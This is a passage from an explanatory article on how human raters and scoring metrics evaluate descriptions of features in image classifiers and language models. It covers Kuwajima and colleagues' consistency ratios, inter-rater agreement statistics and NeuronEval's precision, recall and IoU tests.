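| Low physical ratio | The layers up to the described one capture too few visual attributes | Add layers before it |
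| Low logical ratio | The later layers make poor use of the features | Add layers after it |
| Features right for the picture, class wrong | Too little training data to tell similar classes apart | Collect more images of those classes |
| Features fit the picture and the predicted class, but the dataset gives another class | The dataset is wrong | Review the dataset's class |

CaffeNet's confusion of two black dog breeds illustrates the call for more data. It mistook a groenendael for a flat-coated retriever, and the features listed were very similar to those for a groenendael. More photographs might well help, but the network might already contain the information needed to separate the breeds without using it. The explanation reduces each class to five features that are either on or off, so two breeds could look identical in it while differing in a sixth feature or in how strongly the same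 five respond.

In another error, the network classified a brambling, a small bird, as a snake. The bird sat on a tiled roof, and the explanation listed "squiggle," which fits the wavy edges between the tiles. Kuwajima and colleagues call the mistake understandable and suggest that "roof tile" might have been a fairer label for the picture, because the tiles filled much more of it than the bird did. The squiggles probably did contribute to the prediction. Bird features may have been active too, but the method would have left them out once the prediction was "snake," so their absence from the explanation doesn't mean the network missed the bird.

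An example in the workshop version shows how the rule about dataset errors could work. The dataset labels a picture as an analog clock and the network classified it as a cassette player, but it shows an oscilloscope. The descriptions, among them "rounded" and "square windows," suit the picture quite well. A reviewer who followed the rule would find a real mistake in the dataset, but the rule wouldn't help them notice that the network's answer was also wrong, because these descriptions suit a cassette player too.

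The cases with correct predictions are harder to interpret. One photograph of a cassette player has a high physical ratio and a low logical one. Kuwajima and colleagues think that channels 196 and 171 may respond to the two large speakers, one on each side. The annotator had described these channels as rubber tires or rounded shapes, and raters saw no reason why those features would indicate a cassette player. If Kuwajima and colleagues are right, the network made no error, and better wording would raise the logical ratio.

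A photograph of a baseball also has a high physical ratio and a low logical one, but here the network's probability was 1.0. This time Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that the network may reason in ways people can't understand. They draw similar conclusions from an explanation that mentions fur where the picture shows none, and from one for a barber chair that mentions sharp roofs or caps, accumulated fine boxes or circles, and rubber tires. In their view, such cases reveal an essential complexity that no analysis can make transparent.

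That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The description "furs" may be wrong or incomplete, as "fur" was for the imaginary feature that responded to ears. A researcher could find out by collecting more pictures that activate the feature and revising its description. The researcher would have reason to suspect that the feature has no meaning people can grasp only if several careful revisions failed.

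### How much agreement would wrong descriptions get?

A mean of 0.75 is impressive only if raters reject most wrong descriptions, and Kuwajima and colleagues didn't measure whether they do. If raters also accept three quarters of the wrong descriptions, the score is worthless. The study could have tested this by showing some raters the ambulance with the descriptions for a tabby cat, keeping the pictures, questions and number of descriptions the same. The difference in scores between the true and shuffled pairings would have shown how much of the agreement was due to the descriptions.

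Money probably didn't prevent the collection of a second set of answers. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid six cents for 15 judgments on the same marketplace. At that rate, another 12,800 answers would cost about $51, though the rate might need to be higher because reading three descriptions takes longer than ticking the pictures that contain a lizard.

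*CoSy* (2024), which presents an automatic way of scoring descriptions, also uses this kind of control in a test on 50 output neurons, whose correct descriptions are their class names. The correct descriptions consistently scored high and randomly chosen ones low. A program produced these scores, so we can't infer from them how Kuwajima and colleagues' raters would have behaved.

People can be swayed by an explanation even when its content is random. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, showed people a program's predictions and asked them to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the words that mattered most to the program were also highlighted, people followed its prediction 78.7 percent of the time. With the same number of words highlighted at random, they followed it 73.4 percent of the time, still significantly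 more often than with no highlighting. The true explanation therefore had some effect, but much of the gain came from having any explanation at all. Following a prediction isn't the same as approving a description, but people who judge whether a description fits a set of images are probably open to a similar influence.

The answer format may have added to the agreement. DeCastellarnau (2017) reviewed survey research in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* and reports that people tend to agree when a scale runs from "agree" to "disagree." Scales that name the property itself measure better, such as "How relevant is this description to the picture?" with answers from "not at all" to "completely." If one answer in five were automatic agreement, the rest would need to be favorable only 69 percent of the time to produce 0.75. Random mistakes, however, would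 have lowered the agreement. Oikarinen and Yan's group found that raters on Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even on clear concepts. Random mistakes at that rate would turn a true agreement of 0.84 into 0.75. Without a control, no one can tell which distortion was larger.

The wording of the descriptions also makes agreement more likely. One channel in the workshop version responds to "fine lattice patterns, thin rods, fine horizontal/vertical lines or rectangle lattice patterns," and most photographs of a street or a room contain at least one of these. If each of four alternatives had an independent 30 percent chance of fitting an unrelated photograph, at least one would fit 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, of such photographs. An explanation with three such features gives a rater up to a dozen chances to find something relevant, and raters are asked only about "the whole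 or parts" of the picture.

The cassette player shows that this happened at least once. Raters found its descriptions relevant to the picture, even though the researchers themselves considered "rubber tires" the wrong words for speakers. Presumably "rounded" was enough. The physical ratio therefore failed to catch a description that everyone involved would have wanted to correct. (A description can be too broad without being false, and other scores expose that better.)

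*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a human study in which each participant rated one description at a time, without seeing competing ones. According to the paper, this design may inflate the ratings of short descriptions, particularly those with a single concept. A rater might accept "rubber tires or heads of birds" because the image shows tires, or reject it because the birds seem out of place. Kuwajima and colleagues could have estimated the effect by splitting some of their "or" descriptions and having people rate the parts.

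### Why "fur" can never prove "dog"

The question about the class is whether the descriptions are sufficient for it. People who take it literally should nearly always answer no. Many things with fur aren't dogs, and adding a snout and animal legs doesn't rule out a fox. Joining descriptions with "or" makes the literal standard even harder to meet, because an object needs to match only one of them. A bicycle, for example, satisfies "rubber tires or heads of birds."

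Since the mean was 0.70, most raters evidently didn't take the question literally. They probably asked themselves whether the descriptions go well with the class, which is a sensible question but a much easier one. Others may have kept to the wording and disagreed. Two raters could then hold exactly the same view of fur and dogs and give opposite answers, so a low ratio might reflect the reading of the question more than the quality of the explanation. (How far raters agree beyond what chance would produce is a separate matter, and a mean can't reveal it.)

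The method of choosing features also makes agreement easier. Every explanation for the class "ambulance" draws on the same five features, which the researchers selected because they are common in ambulances. Raters didn't see the picture for this question, so they could judge only a selection of up to three of those five features, and there are just 25 possible selections. The logical ratio is therefore mostly a score for a class and its list of usual features, and it varies between photographs of the same class only when the selected features differ.

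A multiple-choice question would have avoided most of these difficulties. Raters could have seen the descriptions and the names of all 32 classes, and picked the class that fit best. "Fur" could then support "dog" without proving it, and random guessing would give a known baseline of about 3 percent. Wrong answers would also show which class the descriptions suggest, for example if everyone given the explanation of a baseball picked "motor vehicle."

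### The network grades itself

The inference consistency ratio looks like the other two because it also runs from 0 to 1, but it measures something different. CaffeNet computes a score *s* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀₀₀))

The ratio is the largest of these thousand probabilities. They always add up to 1, so similar classes split the probability between them. If the network gives 0.48 to "flat-coated retriever" and 0.45 to "groenendael," the ratio is only 0.48, even though the two black dog breeds total 0.93 and most people would accept either name. So a mean ratio of 0.48, compared with 0.75 for the descriptions, doesn't necessarily mean that pictures fit their predicted classes less well than they fit the descriptions.

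A high probability doesn't prove a good fit either. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that, on several image and language tasks, the probabilities modern networks give don't match how often they are right. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested the version of AlexNet that comes with the Caffe software, a close relative of CaffeNet if not the same network. They started from random images, kept those to which the network gave the highest probabilities, altered them slightly and repeated the process thousands of times. Many of the resulting patterns mean nothing to a person, but the network assigned them to familiar classes with a probability above 99 percent.

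One of these patterns, which the network classified as a baseball, consists of red stitching on a white background. This suggests another interpretation of the baseball in Kuwajima and colleagues' study. The network may need only a few distinctive details to reach a probability of 1.0, even though people who know what a baseball is would consider those details insufficient. If so, the low logical ratio correctly showed that the network accepts evidence that people consider too weak. However, Nguyen and colleagues evolved their images to get high probabilities, so those images can't show how the network handles an ordinary photograph of a ball.

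The researchers could easily have made the missing measurement by asking twenty raters per photograph whether the predicted class suits the picture. All three comparisons would then have rested on people's judgments. The researchers could also have reported the network's probability next to these ratings and looked at the photographs on which the two disagree.

### A low ratio doesn't say what to repair

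The general rule is that a low logical ratio calls for more layers after the described one. Yet Kuwajima and colleagues attribute the low ratio for the cassette player to the wording, and the one for the baseball to the limits of human understanding. A low logical ratio therefore has three possible explanations, and the wording is by far the easiest to test. Someone could replace "rubber tires" with "a pair of large round parts" and ask new raters. If the ratio rose, rebuilding the network would have been unnecessary. A low physical ratio also has several possible explanations. The annotator may have misjudged a folder, the threshold may have let through a barely active feature, or the explanation may have listed one feature where raters expected three.

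Kuwajima and colleagues noticed that some photographs with a low physical ratio have fewer than three features in their explanations, and that the network's probability for them is also low. They take this as a sign that their account of the network's reasoning is not far from the truth. The pattern supports a link between the usual features of a class and the network's confidence. But it would also appear if unusual photographs produced fewer of the usual activations and less certain predictions, whether or not these features influenced the predictions.

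The study did not test any of the suggested repairs, such as adding a layer or collecting more images of groenendaels, by measuring the ratios before and after. Later evidence gives little reason to expect that a larger network would help raters. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Participants saw examples of images that activate a feature strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more strongly. They were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither larger networks nor far more training images made the features easier to predict, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. This isn't a direct test of the proposed repair, because participants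 used pictures without any descriptions and the paper compared different designs instead of adding layers to one.

Testing this directly would mean adding layers to CaffeNet and training it again, after which channel 196 may no longer respond to speakers or anything else it responded to before. An annotator would have to describe all 256 channels again, so a higher ratio could come from the new network or from the new descriptions. To separate the two, several annotators would need to describe both networks without knowing which was which.

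## What else have raters been asked, and how far do they agree?

Kuwajima and colleagues asked people to approve or reject descriptions, but included no wrong descriptions for comparison. Other researchers have given raters different tasks, in several cases with a control, and the answers don't all prove the same thing. For example, accepting "fur" as a description of fifteen spaniels shows much less than correctly picking which of two new photographs activates the feature.

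### Approving a description

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write their own descriptions of features. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify places. For each feature, a worker looked at the active regions of the 60 images that activated it most, wrote down what they had in common, and marked any that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60 percent of the features had a theme that fit more than three quarters of their images.

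As a control, the researchers included three images with strongly negative scores, and workers couldn't submit until they had marked these as misfits. This check stops people from clicking through without looking, but it doesn't discourage vague descriptions. If all 60 images show table lamps, a worker who writes "indoor objects" gets the same perfect score as one who writes "table lamps."

Bau and colleagues asked raters to judge existing phrases rather than write their own. The raters saw 15 top-activating images with the active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from the people in the 2014 study. The researchers kept only the 882 of 1,376 features for which raters accepted the human phrase, then asked a second group to judge those human phrases again.

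| Layer | Features kept | Human phrase accepted by second group | Network Dissection's word accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The first group had accepted all of these human phrases, but the second group rejected between 9 and 24 percent of them, which shows how much the ratings depend on the rater. It is therefore fairer to compare Network Dissection's 71 percent in the last layer with the 91 percent of human phrases that the second group accepted than with 100 percent.

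However, the percentages leave out more than a third of the features, presumably the hardest to describe. In the first layer, the percentage covers 57 features, and raters accepted Network Dissection's word for about 21 of them. The table gives no result for the layer's other 39 features.

Unlike the previous two studies, Oikarinen and Weng's crowdsourced study of CLIP-Dissect measured how often raters accept a wrong description. Three raters per channel looked at the ten images that activate it most and rated the description from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5. Ratings averaged 3.57 across up to 200 random channels in each of ten layers. For ten channels per layer, the researchers replaced the description with a random word from CLIP-Dissect's list, and ratings for these words averaged 2.61.

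If raters had recognized every random word as wrong and used the scale as intended, the random words would have averaged close to 1, not 2.61. Some may have fit by luck, but Oikarinen and Weng considered the score higher than expected and attributed it to noise. The real descriptions scored 0.96 points higher than the random ones, which is 40 percent of the 2.39 points available between 2.61 and 5. This difference is still clear evidence that the descriptions convey something.

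All of these raters judged only top-activating images. Oikarinen and Weng also sampled images with lower activations, for the channels that CLIP-Dissect described most successfully. The descriptions generally suited images from the top 0.1 percent of activations, but were only slightly related to many images from the top 1 or 5 percent.

### Writing a description independently

A rater who reads "animal legs" before looking at the pictures will probably look for legs. The people who wrote MILAN's training data passed a short qualification test, then described the highlighted regions in their own words without seeing a suggested description first.

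*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* uses BERTScore to compare the machine's text with the raters'. BERTScore uses a language model to turn the words of both texts into lists of numbers, then calculates how closely they match, so "dog" and "puppy" count as similar. On four networks left out of MILAN's training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. An ordinary captioning version of MILAN, without the penalty on common descriptions, scored between 0.27 and 0.34.

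These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. A score of 0.35 is excellent if two people describing the same feature score 0.4 against each other, but poor if they score 0.8. The style of a description also affects its score. The logical formulas of Compositional Explanations scored no more than 0.03, far below Network Dissection's single words. The paper attributes this partly to a smaller vocabulary and partly to the complexity of the formulas, so the gap does not mean that the formulas are a tenth as accurate.

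A correct description can also score poorly because it differs from the human wording. For one feature, a person wrote "sea life" and MILAN produced "similar color patterns." The paper counts this as a failure because MILAN's phrase is vague, but photographs of sea life may well have similar colors. Descriptions can also share most of their words and still make different predictions, as "dogs facing left" and "dogs facing right" do. The comparison therefore works best as a sanity check, which is what the paper calls it. The paper's proposed final test is whether descriptions help people learn something they can act on.

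### Predicting which image activates the feature

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) gave raters a task without words. Raters saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activate it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. The network's activations determine the right answer, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what fits. Zimmermann and colleagues later used the same kind of task to compare networks.

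The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92 percent of the time when the examples were photographs. With synthetic images, which a program had generated to activate the channel as much as possible, they were right 82 percent of the time. Without any examples, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This control shows that the right answers weren't obvious from the pairs themselves, for example because one photograph was more striking than the other.

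Since guessing is right half the time, the percentages flatter the participants. Suppose someone knows the answer in a share *k* of trials and guesses in the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 92 percent then means knowing the answer 84 percent of the time, and 82 percent means knowing it 64 percent of the time.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the examples. Participants were 73 percent accurate when shown a single strongly activating photograph, and 91 percent accurate when shown nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. Adding weakly activating images tended to help, and three participants in the study said these images were important to their decisions. Most of the annotators and explainers described so far saw only strongly activating examples. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who weren't, which suggests that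 raters don't need this expertise.

To get the best performance possible, Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. Pairs with more similar activations would have been harder. Choosing correctly also doesn't imply that a participant could put the pattern into words. The researchers write that participants were often surprised to be correct and couldn't identify the reasons for their choices.

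Participants' opinions of the synthetic images were a poor guide to how well they could use them. Their ratings of how intuitive the images seemed varied widely and were neutral on average, yet they could use the images to predict activations much better than chance.

The same design could test a description if participants saw the text instead of the example images. For the imaginary feature that responds to ears, a good pair would be the hairless terrier and the brown bear seen from behind, because anyone who relied on the description "fur" would wrongly choose the bear. A spaniel and a frog would be a useless pair, because participants would choose the spaniel whether the description was "fur" or "ears".

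### Scoring blind

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three raters scored 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents from the small language model Pythia-70M for readability, meaning how easily a person can understand the pattern. They gave each feature two scores from 1 to 5, one for the tokens that activate it and one for the tokens it promotes. The study hid each feature's source because raters who know that a feature comes from an SAE, and expect SAEs to work, may try harder to find a pattern in it.

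The difference between latents and neurons is sometimes easy to see. One latent's list of input tokens includes "north," "west," "east" and "South," while one of the better neurons has "gap," "als," "going," "3" and "mit." On average the latents scored higher, but the difference was smaller in the human ratings than in most of the automatic measures. Raters mostly gave scores from 2 to 4, which limits how large a difference the ratings can show. Blinding removes one bias from the comparison, but a readable list isn't evidence for any particular description of the feature.

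Liu and colleagues asked two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to check DAFI, their agent for describing SAE latents. Both examined the same 40 latents, without seeing each other's ratings or the scores a language model had already given. They rated on five-point scales how well the input description fit, how well the output description fit, and how plausible the text relating the two was. They also labeled each relation "equivalent" (the latent promotes the concept that activates it), "shift" (it promotes a different but related concept) or "break" (there is no coherent connection).

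The sample was stratified to include latents with low, middle and high automatic scores, which matters a great deal for measuring agreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Li and colleagues take the terms "reliability" and "validity" from measurement theory. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, including when a different person does the rating, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. It can't establish validity, because raters can agree on a wrong answer, but a measure whose results are mostly noise can't be valid.

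The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high just because both raters say yes to most items. For example, if two raters judge 100 descriptions, both say yes to 90, and each alone says yes to 5 of the other 10, their agreement is 90% even though they never both say no.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
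| First rater: yes | 90 | 5 |
| First rater: no | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 percent of the items. But each rater says yes 95 times, and two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would both say yes to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the items and both say no to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. They would agree 90.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

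Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05.

The two raters never rejected the same description, so the table contains no evidence that they can tell a bad description from a good one. They may still have been paying attention, since careful raters would produce the same kind of table if nearly all 100 descriptions were good.

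Wrong descriptions would provide that evidence. Suppose the researchers add 100 of them, and the raters both reject 90 and split on the rest as before. They still agree on 90 percent of the items, but each now says yes to half of the 200, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. Kappa is higher even though the raters are no more careful, because it depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Comparing the kappas of two studies can therefore be misleading if one of them had hardly any bad descriptions.

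For ratings from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

With quadratic weights, Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared difference after pairing their scores at random. A four-point gap therefore counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

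Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it handles any number of raters, missing answers, and both ordered and unordered categories. Its Dₑ comes from everyone's ratings pooled, so one consistently strict rater lowers alpha. For the 100 descriptions, alpha is also about −0.05. Fleiss' kappa extends plain kappa to many raters and, like plain kappa, ignores how far apart two ratings are.

Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau measure only whether raters put the items in the same order. Tau is the share of item pairs that two raters order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways, so it would be 1 even if one rater scored every feature exactly one point lower than the other. Li and colleagues report values between 0.73 and 0.79 for their three pairs of raters. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.76 means two raters would order 88 percent of the item pairs the same way.

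The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in the ratings by its source. In the version that matters here, the reliability of a single rating is

ICC = Vᵢ / (Vᵢ + Vᵣ + Vₑ)

Vᵢ is the variance due to real differences between items, Vᵣ is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and Vₑ is the remaining variance. For the average of *k* raters, the formula divides Vᵣ and Vₑ by *k*, so averaging improves reliability. But if the items barely differ, Vᵢ is close to zero, and even sensible raters get a low ICC.

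### Within one point, and no better than chance

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report several of these statistics side by side in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*. For each component of a network, they store a structured record, called a Manifestation Unit, of the concepts the component responds to, the components it resembles and the ways to change its effect. A language model looks up these records to answer questions such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" The researchers built one such system for a network that generates faces and another for an image classifier.

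Nine people rated each system's answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness. The answers are longer and more varied than feature descriptions, so the scores provide little evidence about whether people can judge a phrase like "fur," but the pattern of agreement is still useful.

| Statistic, averaged over the seven qualities | Face generator | Image classifier |
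|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Identical ratings | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |
| ICC for one rater | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| ICC for the average of the raters | 0.377 | 0.353 |

Chouman and colleagues acknowledge that kappa, alpha and the ICC are low by the usual standards, but argue that the raters agree in practice. Most ratings are within a point of each other, and experts give lower ratings than beginners, which lowers these statistics even if everyone agrees on which answers are better. They consider the difference in expertise a strength.

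The agreement within one point is much weaker evidence than it looks, because most ratings were high. If raters ignored the answers and chose ratings at random, giving a 5 with probability 0.35, a 4 with probability 0.40, a 3 with probability 0.20 and a 2 with probability 0.05, their average rating would be 4.05. Two such raters would give identical ratings 32.5 percent of the time and be within one point of each other 78.5 percent of the time. These are almost exactly the figures for the face generator.

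Expertise explains only a small part of the disagreement. For the face generator, beginners averaged 4.17 and experts 3.76, a gap of 0.41 points, or 0.17 when squared. In the table, 46.3 percent of pairs of ratings differ by one point and 21.6 percent by at least two, so the average squared difference is at least 0.463 + 4 × 0.216 = 1.33. Even if every pair had consisted of one beginner and one expert, the gap between their averages would account for only about an eighth of that. The image classifier had a larger gap of 0.65 points, and the same calculation gives about 30 percent. Some individuals may have been strict or lenient for reasons unrelated to expertise.

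Chouman and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which measures how far several raters agree on an order and runs from 0 to 1. Here the order is of the seven qualities, such as coherence above usefulness, so W doesn't measure whether the raters agreed on which answers were better. W was 0.26 for one system and 0.08 for the other. With nine raters, these values correspond to average rank correlations between two raters of about 0.17 and −0.03. A consistently strict expert wouldn't lower W, so it should have been high if strictness were the main problem.

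A more favorable explanation is that the answers hardly differed in quality. The researchers' automatic check found that more than 94 percent of them quoted the stored statistics accurately, so raters had few factual errors to find. The evaluation would then resemble the 100 mostly good descriptions, and a kappa near zero would be unsurprising. In that case the mean of 4 may still reflect general satisfaction with the system, but the ratings can't be used to identify the better answers. Averaging wouldn't help much, because the ICC for one rater is 0.066, and it would take more than 40 raters per answer to raise the ICC of the average to 0.75.

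Including some answers with altered figures would have helped to tell these possibilities apart. If raters had marked those answers down for correctness, the low kappa would have resulted from the original answers being good. If they had not, the high ratings would have been very weak evidence that the original answers were correct.

### Two raters and forty features

Liu and colleagues found much better agreement. Their two annotators rated the plausibility of the text relating input and output with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84, meaning that the average squared difference between their ratings was 16 percent of what random pairing would produce. Their ratings were within one point of each other on 92.5 percent of the latents.

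The 0.84 isn't directly comparable with the Fleiss' kappa of −0.02, because only the first statistic gives partial credit for close ratings. But Krippendorff's alpha can also give partial credit, and Chouman and colleagues, who describe it as suitable for ordered ratings, found it near zero too. The difference between the studies is therefore real, though its cause is less clear. Liu and colleagues' annotators shared a specialty and judged a specific claim against evidence, and the stratified sample gave them both good and bad cases to tell apart.

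Liu and colleagues counted a rating of at least 4 as a pass, and the two annotators agreed on whether 37 of the 40 latents passed, with a kappa of 0.83. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 57 percent, so both annotators must have rated a fair number of latents below 4, unlike the raters who said yes to 95 out of 100. With only 40 latents, though, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 80 to 97 percent.

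The annotators agreed less about the kind of relation. They chose the same label for 70 percent of the latents, with an unweighted kappa of 0.58. Together these imply a chance agreement of about 29 percent. If two people use three labels in the same proportions, their chance agreement is at least a third, so the annotators must have used the labels in different proportions. One may have counted a looser connection as a "shift" where the other saw a "break." More careful definitions might fix that, but asking the same annotators to concentrate harder probably wouldn't.

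The annotators' pass decisions also matched those of the language model that had scored the latents, on 38 and 37 latents. All of these comparisons concern plausibility. The annotators also rated how well the input and output descriptions fit, but Liu and colleagues don't report how far they agreed on those ratings. Of the three questions, the one about the input description comes closest to testing whether "fur" is right.

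### When disagreement is a mistake

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them slips, for example by overlooking a lizard in a picture or clicking the wrong button, and would answer differently if asked again. Other disagreements come from the description, the question or the feature, and would remain if everyone took more care. Taking the majority answer from more raters can correct for slips, but if the description is ambiguous, it only hides the ambiguity.

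With enough raters, the size of the split helps to distinguish slips from other causes of disagreement. Suppose a description clearly fits, and each rater independently slips 10 percent of the time. Three raters will disagree on 27 percent of such items, so a slip could easily explain a vote of two to one. Among 20 raters, eight or more would slip on the same item less than once in 2,000 times, so a vote of twelve to eight is almost certainly due to something else. Kuwajima and colleagues had 20 raters per photograph, so their data could have shown which descriptions divided people, but the averages don't show this.

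Asking the same rater again after a while would help too. Slips should mostly disappear the second time, while someone who thinks wool isn't fur will reject the sheep again.

Raters often disagree about the standard for judging a description. Before their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge the descriptions of 500 channels by answering "yes," "maybe" or "no." The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4 percent of the channels, and one said "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4 percent. Under the guidelines, "maybe" could mean that the description suited about half of the images, or that it suited most of them but was too general. If ten pictures show dogs and the description is "animals," one evaluator may say "yes" because it is true and the other "maybe" because it is vague. Separate questions about truth and specificity would have shown that they agree about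 the pictures.

In other cases the pictures support more than one description. Bau and colleagues show a channel that Network Dissection labeled "crosswalk" and a person labeled "horizontal lines." Careful raters who saw only the top-activating images could approve either phrase. In their study, the second group also accepted human phrases more often in the last layer, where many features respond to objects, than in earlier layers, where shapes and textures are more common. Perhaps people find it harder to settle on words for a texture. Textures don't seem much harder to recognize, since Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted activations well across most layers.

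Raters can also disagree because no short description is right. Oikarinen and Weng chose channels at random and estimated that 20 to 30 percent of them, depending on the network, have no simple explanation. If a channel responds to cats, car fronts and something nobody can name, one rater may accept "cats" because it covers half of the pictures, and another may reject it because it misses the other half. Neither rater is wrong, and rewording the description won't make them agree.

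Raters can also agree on a wrong description. CLIP-Dissect described one channel in the first layer of ResNet-152 as "underwater." Oikarinen and Weng think the channel probably responds to something closer to blue, and they note that the human annotators made the same mistake. The mistake is understandable because underwater photographs are mostly blue. More raters looking at the same pictures would probably have agreed on the same wrong description. A photograph of a blue car on dry land would have been more useful, because it fits "blue" but not "underwater."

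## Which score exposes a description that is too broad or too narrow?

Suppose a feature responds to dogs, and raters see only the ten photographs that activate it most. They will accept "dog" as a description, but they have just as much reason to accept "animal," since every dog is an animal. Photographs of horses and frogs would show that "animal" is too broad, because they don't activate the feature, but for the same reason the raters don't see them. Other scores have the opposite weakness, and a description that is too narrow, such as "poodle," gets full marks.

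Oikarinen and colleagues looked for scores that detect both overly broad and overly narrow descriptions. They wrote the evaluations from 19 earlier studies in one mathematical form, NeuronEval, and then tested the scoring formulas.

### Two columns and a formula

NeuronEval treats the column of activations as an activation vector *a* and the column of concept judgments, each from 0 to 1, as a concept vector *c*. A metric is a formula that turns the two vectors into one score, s(a, c).

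Evaluations can differ in the metric, the source of the concept vector, the choice of inputs, and whether each vector entry represents a whole input or part of one, such as a pixel or a token. Network Dissection, for example, takes its concept vector from annotated pixels and uses IoU as the metric. If a language model predicts activations from a description, its predictions serve as the concept vector.

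The imaginary "fur" feature shows how much the metric matters. On the six photographs, *a* is (9, 8, 7, 6, 0, 0) and *c* for "fur" is (1, 0, 1, 0.6, 1, 0). One metric is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, and r ranges from −1 to 1. The value of r is 0.16 for "fur" and 0.97 for "ears," which fits the first four photographs but not the last two.

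Now suppose raters look only at the four photographs that activate the feature. Most of them see fur in three of the four, so "fur" scores 0.75, which seems respectable. This share is the description's recall:

recall = inputs that strongly activate the feature and show the concept / inputs that strongly activate the feature

Dividing the same number by all inputs that show the concept gives precision:

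precision = inputs that strongly activate the feature and show the concept / inputs that show the concept

Precision and recall have these meanings when we treat the description as a prediction of when the feature will be active. The two names swap if we treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which is equally valid. The 2014 study of features in place classifiers used this second convention, so its precision is recall in NeuronEval.

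### A feature that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature is active on the first three, so the right description is "pet."

| Description | Pictures it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
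| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal," and precision is the same for "pet," "dog" and "cat." Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU or a perfect F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank descriptions in the same order.

Making descriptions vaguer can produce high recall. For example, "something visible" has a recall of 1 for every feature in every image classifier. The physical consistency ratio of Kuwajima and colleagues is also biased toward vague descriptions, because their raters judged descriptions only for features that were active on the photograph.

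Many common faults make a description too broad or too narrow. "Cats" is too narrow for a polysemantic feature that responds to cats and car fronts. "Birds" is too broad for a feature that responds only to birds in flight, as is "grass" for the channel that responds to grass near animals. A description can also be both, like "fur" for the ear detector.

### Removing labels and adding them

A good metric should score a correct description higher than a version that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests, which start from a feature and the concept that best describes it.

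For each input that shows the concept, the missing labels test removes the concept label with probability one half. The altered concept vector behaves like a description that is too narrow, as if "dog" covered a random half of all dogs. The extra labels test adds the label to inputs that don't show the concept. If *k* of *n* inputs show the concept, each of the others receives the label with probability k/(n − k), which doubles the number of labeled inputs on average. The resulting vector behaves like a description that is too broad.

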